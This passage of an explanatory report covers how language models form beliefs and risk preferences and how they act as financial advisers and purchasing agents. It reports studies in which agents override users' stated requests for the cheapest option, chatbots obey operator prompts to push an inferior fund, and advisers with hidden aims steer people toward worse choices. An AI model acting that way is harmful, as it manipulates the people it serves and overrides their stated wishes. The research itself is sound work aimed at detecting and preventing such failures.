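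The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian answer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true choices. The untrained model was close to the 33% expected by chance. The program's best guesses were more useful for training than the correct answers because they depend only on the evidence so far, so the model can learn to reproduce them. After one round, a user who picked a cheap, short flight might care about price or about duration. The correct answer in the next round depends on which, and the model doesn't yet have the evidence to tell.

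The comparison favours the first copy because the test measures agreement with the program that taught it. But the first copy's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then found information about the user's tastes in both copies' internal activations, but the copy trained on true choices used it less in its recommendations. Transferring the Bayesian-trained copy's internal beliefs into this copy improved its recommendations, though not to the same level. Bayesian training thus improved both the beliefs and their use. All the tests used the flight task, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to tasks such as forecasting defaults.

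### Training a chosen attitude to risk

A preference has no correct value to train towards, but a developer can choose a target. Wang and colleagues picked a utility function, generated choices from it, and tried to make models follow it. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not work. By contrast, GPT-4o and Qwen readily copied a short description of human behaviour. However, the models Wang and colleagues used were much smaller and had to infer the rule from the example choices.

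Fine-tuning did work, especially when done on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on new lotteries after this training. Since the target choices include some randomness, even the true utility function can't predict all of them.

| Target | Two options | Best possible | Four options | Best possible |
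|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 92.2% | 94.3% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Prospect theory, λ = 2.25 | 92.6% | 94.7% | 72.7% | 83.9% |

The method can train a model to be loss-averse about as easily as it can train one to follow expected utility theory, so it gives the model whatever preferences the developer chose, whether or not they are rational or suit the user. The training partly carried over to lotteries with four options. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, it changed answers about financial risks more than those about health, ethics or leisure.

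As a side effect, the model trained toward the most risk-seeking target also rated risky situations as less risky than the other models did. Training aimed at a preference had apparently affected something close to a belief. Developers who make a model more risk-seeking should therefore check whether it has also started to understate risks.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, likewise trained an open model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, with high precision. They had first tested twelve models on portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as 5% and 10% against 12% and 20%. The models had to answer with a single token, which left no room for reasoning. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees, and ranked portfolios consistently. But reordering the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse,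 changed how strongly the models preferred one portfolio to another. A single risk-aversion setting does not describe these distortions, which affect the choice mainly when two portfolios are almost equally attractive.

### Editing a model's internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can also try to remove a bias without retraining. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They took the average difference in activations between the two as the direction of the bias, v, and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered:

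new activation = old activation − α × v

With the best settings, the share of biased answers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B fell by 26% to 32%, for example from 50% to about 36%. But subtracting the learned directions worked only 1.6% better than subtracting a random one, so much of the improvement may come from disturbing the model in any way rather than from removing a bias.

The side effects fit that reading for Qwen, which lost up to 19 percentage points on other benchmarks when the edit targeted judgement biases, while Llama lost less than one point on average. A direction learned from one group of biases also reduced the others almost as much as its own. This may only be another sign that the edit is not specific, although it would normally be good evidence that a correction carries over to new tasks. The judgement questions also mix probabilities with preferences, so the results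 can't show which of the two the edit changed.

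## Delegating financial decisions to a model

Someone who invests for a client should estimate probabilities accurately and follow the client's preferences instead of their own. A language model can fail to do either. It may overestimate the returns on shares, as GPT-4o did when it forecast monthly returns twice as high as those that followed. Its training may also lead it to take more or less risk than the client wants. The two failures can do equal damage, but they need different remedies.

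### Equal losses from a wrong belief and a wrong preference

Merton's formula, which helped to analyse the 2020 crash above, keeps beliefs and preferences apart:

share in stocks = expected premium / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected premium is the expected return on stocks above cash. Suppose the evidence supports a premium of 5% and a volatility of 18%, and the client's risk aversion is 3. Her share in stocks should be 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or 51%. The table shows what happens if her agent gets one or both of the inputs wrong.

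| | Premium | Risk aversion | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the client | 5% | 3 | 51% |
| Agent too optimistic | 7% | 3 | 72% |
| Agent too cautious | 5% | 5 | 31% |
| Agent too optimistic and too cautious | 7% | 5 | 43% |

In this model, a share that is wrong by d costs the client ½ × risk aversion × variance × d² of her wealth each year. The optimistic and cautious agents both choose shares that are wrong by about 21 percentage points, so each costs her about 0.2% a year, or $200 on savings of $100,000.

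Data can expose the optimistic agent's error, at least in principle. But returns on a single market vary so much that it would take about 300 years of data to tell a 7% premium from a 5% one by the usual statistical standard. Testing the model on many past forecasts is quicker.

Only the client, not market data, can show that a risk aversion of 5 is wrong. She could say, for example, how much she would pay to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of her wealth. With a risk aversion of 3 she would pay about 1.5% of her wealth, and with 5 about 2.4%. Her answer may depend on the wording, as people's answers often do, so one question is not enough.

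The last row of the table shows that judging an agent by its portfolio alone can mislead. A share of 43% looks nearly right because the two errors partly cancel out. If the developer corrects only the optimism, the share falls to 31% and the client is worse off. An agent should therefore report its expected premium, volatility estimate and assumed risk aversion as separate numbers.

When the odds were stated, reasoning models chose almost entirely by average payoff, which amounts to a risk aversion near zero. Even at a risk aversion of 0.5, the formula gives a stock share of 309%, so the agent would put everything into stocks and borrow to buy more. Better reasoning makes a model a better delegate only if someone tells it the client's attitude to risk.

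### Whether to honour a client's loss aversion

A harder case is a client who knows what she wants but whose preference looks like a bias. Suppose she is saving for retirement in 30 years, weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (the classic estimate of λ), and wants to avoid shares because they fall so often. Her agent could respect her loss aversion and keep her money in cash, or treat it as a mistake and buy shares.

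There is a good case for respecting an investor's strong dislike of losses. She will live with the losses, and nobody can prove that she minds them too much. If a fall would make her panic and sell, she is better off with a cautious portfolio that she will keep than with a bolder one that she will sell after prices have fallen. An agent allowed to overrule odd preferences also has to decide which ones are odd. Its developers can train it to have almost any attitude to risk, so its judgement on this deserves little deference.

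The case for correcting her is that loss aversion alone does not determine what she should hold. It also depends on how often she checks. Count any return below that of cash as a loss, and suppose that returns follow a normal distribution with the same 5% premium and 18% volatility. Ignoring compounding, an investment entirely in stocks then looks like this:

| She checks | Chance of a loss | Average gain | Average loss | Gain divided by loss |
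|---|---|---|---|---|
| every year | 39% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| every five years | 27% | 31.6% | 6.6% | 4.8 |

The average gain counts losing periods as zero, and the average loss counts winning periods as zero. If value is proportional to money, she accepts stocks when the last column exceeds her λ of 2.25. She therefore rejects stocks if she judges them every year but accepts the same investment if she judges it every five years. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler named this *myopic loss aversion* in 1995. An agent can't act on her loss aversion without also choosing a period, and a yearly one has little to do with a retirement 30 years away.

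Someone defending her caution could reply that she will still see the yearly statements, and that they will upset her. The agent could send her fewer statements, but doing so without her consent would be manipulation.

An agent can show her both rows of the table and ask again, to see whether the explanation changes her preference. If she still refuses shares, the agent should keep her out of them, because she now knows what her caution costs. But if she refuses because she wrongly believes that shares do worse than cash in most years, the agent should correct that belief as it would any other false statement. In either case, the agent should not add loss aversion of its own, such as the kind that GPT-4o copied from a research abstract.

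### What suitability rules require

MiFID II, the European Union's 2014 directive on financial markets, already requires firms that give investment advice to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, her finances and her objectives. Their recommendations must match both her risk tolerance, which is a preference, and her ability to bear losses, which is a fact about her finances. For example, a young doctor with large debts may enjoy taking risks but be unable to bear the losses.

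Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority, firms should also balance a client's self-assessment against objective criteria. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the retail customer's best interest. Brokers may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's.

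These rules fit the division between beliefs and preferences fairly well, since they make the adviser responsible for understanding the product and leave the goals to the client. They don't settle the case of the loss-averse saver, because a questionnaire that records her low risk tolerance doesn't show whether she was thinking about one year or thirty. The rules also impose their duties on firms, and a general-purpose chatbot may recommend a fund without asking about goals, risk tolerance or time horizon.

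Even models that have the information may use it badly. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) summarises two studies of this problem. Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that models could give unsuitable recommendations when a client's preferences were ambiguous or conflicting. Ross and Lo (2026) found that models may rely too much on risk tolerance and respond little to other relevant facts about the client. This mistake would lead a model to recommend shares to the indebted doctor.

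Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and judged the models generally capable of giving suitable advice. But the profiles varied in risk preferences, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience, not in debts or savings, so the good results are compatible with Ross and Lo's criticism.

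### Portfolio advice from current models

The most detailed evidence on advice comes from Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write a prompt that described their finances and requested advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people's whole lives. At each age, a simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt from a survey respondent in a similar position, with the numbers changed to match the simulated person's finances. The researchers used the model again to turn the advice into amounts, which the simulated person followed for a year.

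By the standards of economic theory, most respondents would do better following this advice than continuing as they were. Over 99% of the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, with only small amounts in individual stocks, gold or cryptocurrency. The proportion invested in stocks declined after age 45, and almost everyone over 30 had substantial savings. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

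The model's advice was weaker when it needed to respond to events. It relied on simple rules for saving and withdrawal, recommended cutting spending too sharply after a job loss even when the person had cash, and recommended that retirees spend too little. It also generally didn't advise rebalancing when portfolios drifted. If the client in the example holds 51% in stocks and they rise by 30% while the rest stays flat, stocks become about 58% of her portfolio. She should sell some, because neither her risk aversion nor the expected premium has changed.

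A more technical prompt, which mentioned life-cycle planning and stated all the assumptions, improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing. In the University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, all seven chatbots also used a rule of thumb, recommending that every hypothetical client withdraw 4% of their retirement savings a year. This is standard advice, but giving it to everyone cannot reflect what each person wants.

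Some of the differences between clients came from the model. Simulated people with prompts written by men retired with about 5% more wealth than those with prompts written by women, because the model recommended fewer shares to women. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone.

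The model may have inferred risk aversion from gender. In many surveys, women report lower risk tolerance than men on average, but an adviser who can ask the client does not need to guess from an average. Models also tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as the experiments with survey questions showed. To avoid this, users can state their risk tolerance explicitly, although the study did not test whether doing so removes the gap.

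Other faults concern the choice of products. *Home bias* means holding too much in one's own country's shares. It can come from unrealistic forecasts for domestic companies or from a liking for familiar ones, and the portfolio alone does not show which. High fees are a plainer mistake, since an extra 0.5% a year takes about 14% of a fund's final value after 30 years. Comparing a model's portfolio with a cheap global index fund can expose both faults. University of St.Gallen's *Be careful financial advice from AI comes with risks* describes researchers doing this with portfolios that three models suggested for fictional investors. The researchers warned that models can repeat or even amplify human investment biases.

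### Agents that spend more for wealthier users

An *agent* is a model that can use tools and take actions, such as searching a user's email or booking a flight. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents in about 325,000 runs to see whether they served all users alike. The agents recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200 options. The users were 32 invented people, half wealthy and half in financial trouble, who made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago."

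Eight of the 13 agents consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users, though nobody had told them to consider wealth. The table gives the difference in average recommended price between wealthy and poor users for five of the agents.

| Agent | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
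| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Access to personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, the average price rose by $172 for wealthy users and fell by $14 for poor users. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users.

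This isn't necessarily a failure. The agent has guessed at a preference the user didn't state, and a rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their neutral requests whether users were better or worse off. The insurance choices are harder to defend. Wealthy users got plans with lower deductibles, yet a wealthy person can pay an unexpected $5,000 bill more easily than a poor one. Under the usual assumption that people worry less about a given loss as they get richer, wealthy users need less cover.

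A user who asks for the cheapest flight has stated a clear preference, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who asked for this and $128 to poor ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. A delegate should never let an inferred preference replace a stated one, as happened here.

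Whether hiding information narrowed the gaps depended on which information was hidden. Without access to financial details, the agents' gaps on flights almost vanished. But blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the agent relied more on the remaining information. Agents could also infer wealth from emails on other subjects. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it nearly always chose the two about money, and its gap on flights was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox.

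### When the operator chooses the product

The agents in that study had no instructions to sell anything. A bank or shop that runs a chatbot can give it such instructions in a *system prompt*, a text that the customer usually doesn't see. Greubel and colleagues measured how such instructions can affect investment decisions.

Participants chose how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then picked one of two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. If x is the amount invested each period, the final value is proportional to

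- (x − 2) × 0.91 with Fund A
- (x − 6) × 0.97 with Fund B

Someone who invests 45 units gets 39.1 from fund A or 37.8 from fund B, and someone who invests 100 gets 89.2 from A or 91.2 from B, in each case multiplied by the same market return. A is therefore better up to 66 units and B from 67, whatever the market does. Risk aversion and loss aversion don't affect which fund is better, so choosing the worse one is a mistake.

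A random draw decided which fund the adviser had to promote. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Ordinary person | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| Financial professional | 82.2 | 38.4 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose correctly. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5 mini, raised or lowered that share by more than 20 percentage points, depending on its instructions. It was more persuasive than ordinary people, whether it promoted the better or the worse fund. It also seemed slightly more persuasive than the professionals, but that group was small and the difference for the worse fund was not statistically significant.

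When Greubel and colleagues asked the model to identify the better fund for 1,000 random amounts, with no fund to promote, it was right 99% of the time. Improving its arithmetic would therefore not help the customers it misled, because the fault lay in the operator's instruction.

Warning customers about the bank's financial interest did not help either. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. They followed the advice about as often as investors who got no warning. The warning didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so a more specific one might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, in which labelling the sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

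Financial literacy did not fully protect people from the chatbot's influence. People who invested enough for Fund B to be better tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose correctly on their own. Only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

Customers may not notice when an adviser has steered them badly, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it acts in their interest. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an adviser about everyday decisions. Two of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, which concerned purchases such as a fitness tracker, they shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% of participants called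 one of these two advisers helpful and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

An operator can steer a customer without making false statements or openly recommending a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shop where an assistant asks the customer about two features before a second model picks a product. One version of the assistant is instructed to ask about the sponsored product's best feature but not its competitor's. The customer answers honestly and the second model doesn't know about the sponsor, but it learns only about the preferences that favour the sponsor's product. A risk questionnaire could steer customers in the same way by asking about their hopes for growth but not their need for cash.

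### How readily people adopt an agent's view

Many plans for safe delegation leave the final decision to a person, which protects the client only if that person judges independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic that tested whether people do. Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI agent to estimate whether an advice programme for farms raised productivity, then recommended expanding or ending it. During the analysis they made four choices with two defensible answers each, such as which statistical method to use. For each choice, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to make an honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

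The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An investor could lose control in the same way if she lets an agent choose the period of past returns, the index and the measure of risk, because those choices could determine most of the portfolio before she sees a recommendation.

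In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had formed one. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who already had a view switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Both answers were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error in itself. The analysts were also new to the subject of farming.

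Relying on the agent also had clear benefits. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. So refusing to use an agent in order to stay independent could do more harm than good. It is sensible to accept its help with calculations while keeping control of the choices that depend on what the client wants.

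Checking a model's work becomes harder as people delegate more of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, so they completed less.

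Trust in an AI also carries over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Those whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher after one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People then revised these estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. A user who has seen a chatbot correct her grammar well may therefore trust it too much with her pension, and be slow to change her mind when its forecasts fail.

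A human intermediary can raise trust further. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, by Yang, Bauer and colleagues, compared pure AI investment advice with advice that bankers had reviewed, in a field experiment at a large savings bank. HEC Paris reports that the bankers' involvement did not necessarily lower the quality of the advice, and that customers followed it more closely. This helps clients when the advice is good, but it also makes them more likely to act on bad advice.

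### Telling the model's bias from the operator's instructions

The three main trials differ in where the steering came from:

| Trial | Instruction from the operator | What the model did without one |
|---|---|---|
| Priyanshu and colleagues: purchases | None about wealth | Recommended dearer options to wealthy users |
| Greubel and colleagues: index funds | Promote a fund picked at random | Identified the better fund 99% of the time |
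| Herdağdelen and colleagues: data analysis | Favour an answer picked at random | Chose the same five options in 91% of runs |

The last entry, from Cornelißen, shows that the agent has leanings even when nobody assigns it any. Thousands of clients who use the same model could then get the same debatable choices, so their errors would be correlated.

A developer can find the model's own bias by running it with a neutral prompt and varying only the client. This test would detect the bias in the purchasing agents but not in the index-fund chatbot, which performs almost perfectly on it. To detect the operator's influence, an auditor has to test the finished product with its system prompt in place and compare its recommendations with those the same model makes without that prompt. A regulator that relied on the developer's results would miss a bank that had instructed a model that passed the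 test to sell a bad fund.

An agent with no bias and no hostile instructions can also get its client a worse deal if the other side's agent is stronger. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Agents then traded real goods for them without checking back. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models got better deals and that people with weaker ones didn't notice. Each agent had its client's instructions, so recording preferences carefully does not guarantee a good outcome against a stronger agent.

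### Ways to divide the decision

**The model estimates and the client sets limits.** Priyanshu and colleagues tested a version of this for purchases. Asking for the "cheapest" flight left a gap between rich and poor users, but setting a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated it for most of the capable models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception. A number leaves less room for interpretation than a word such as "cheap" or "cautious".

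The client in the example could limit the share of her portfolio held in stocks. If she caps it at 55%, the optimistic agent can no longer choose 72%, and the yearly cost of its error on $100,000 falls from about $200 to about $6. The cap does not affect the cautious agent's choice of 31%, so she also needs a minimum. Choosing sensible limits requires some idea of the right share. Software outside the model should enforce them, because some of the purchasing agents did not follow even a plain request for the cheapest option.

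**The model states probabilities and a fixed rule turns them into a choice.** This removes any gap between the model's stated beliefs and the choice. In the lending experiments by Sun, Wang and colleagues, a fixed rule would have prevented losses from ignoring the stated probability, but not losses from stating a wrong probability. It would therefore have helped GPT-5.5 mainly when reasoning was off.

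A rule also passes on every error in its inputs. In the portfolio formula, each extra percentage point of expected premium adds about 10 points to the share in stocks. If a change of wording moved the model's forecast from 5% to 7%, the rule would produce the 72% portfolio. The rule therefore works best when its result is limited and the model can make only small adjustments to a forecast based on long-run data.

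**The agent asks the same question in several ways before moving money.** It could describe a fund in terms of gains and then losses, reverse the order of the options, and compare a one-year horizon with a ten-year one. As with Potash's rewordings, averaging the answers would reduce errors that vary with the wording, but not those that persist across wordings. Potash's experiment measured coherence, so it doesn't show how many bad trades this check would stop.

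When a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, the right response depends on whether the answer is a forecast or a preference. If the model forecasts 4% under one wording and 8% under another, it can average them or look for better data. If its preferred portfolio changes when outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, averaging makes no sense, because the missing information is the client's preference. The model should show her both descriptions and ask which portfolio she prefers. Consistent answers aren't necessarily good, since a model that picks the same options in 91% of runs would easily pass a consistency check even if those options were poor.

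**The client commits first.** Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. Their trial did not test either proposal. Analysts abandoned an existing view in 60% of cases, which suggests that forming an opinion first offers limited protection on its own. A written number, such as a maximum loss, may hold up better than an opinion because any later change to it is visible.

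Using a second model to check the first works only if the two make different mistakes. In the purchasing trial, models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family tended to recommend expensive options to the same invented users, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, so a second opinion from another company's model could easily have confirmed the first. A price limit or a simple fee calculation is a more independent check, because it doesn't depend on what any model has inferred about the client.
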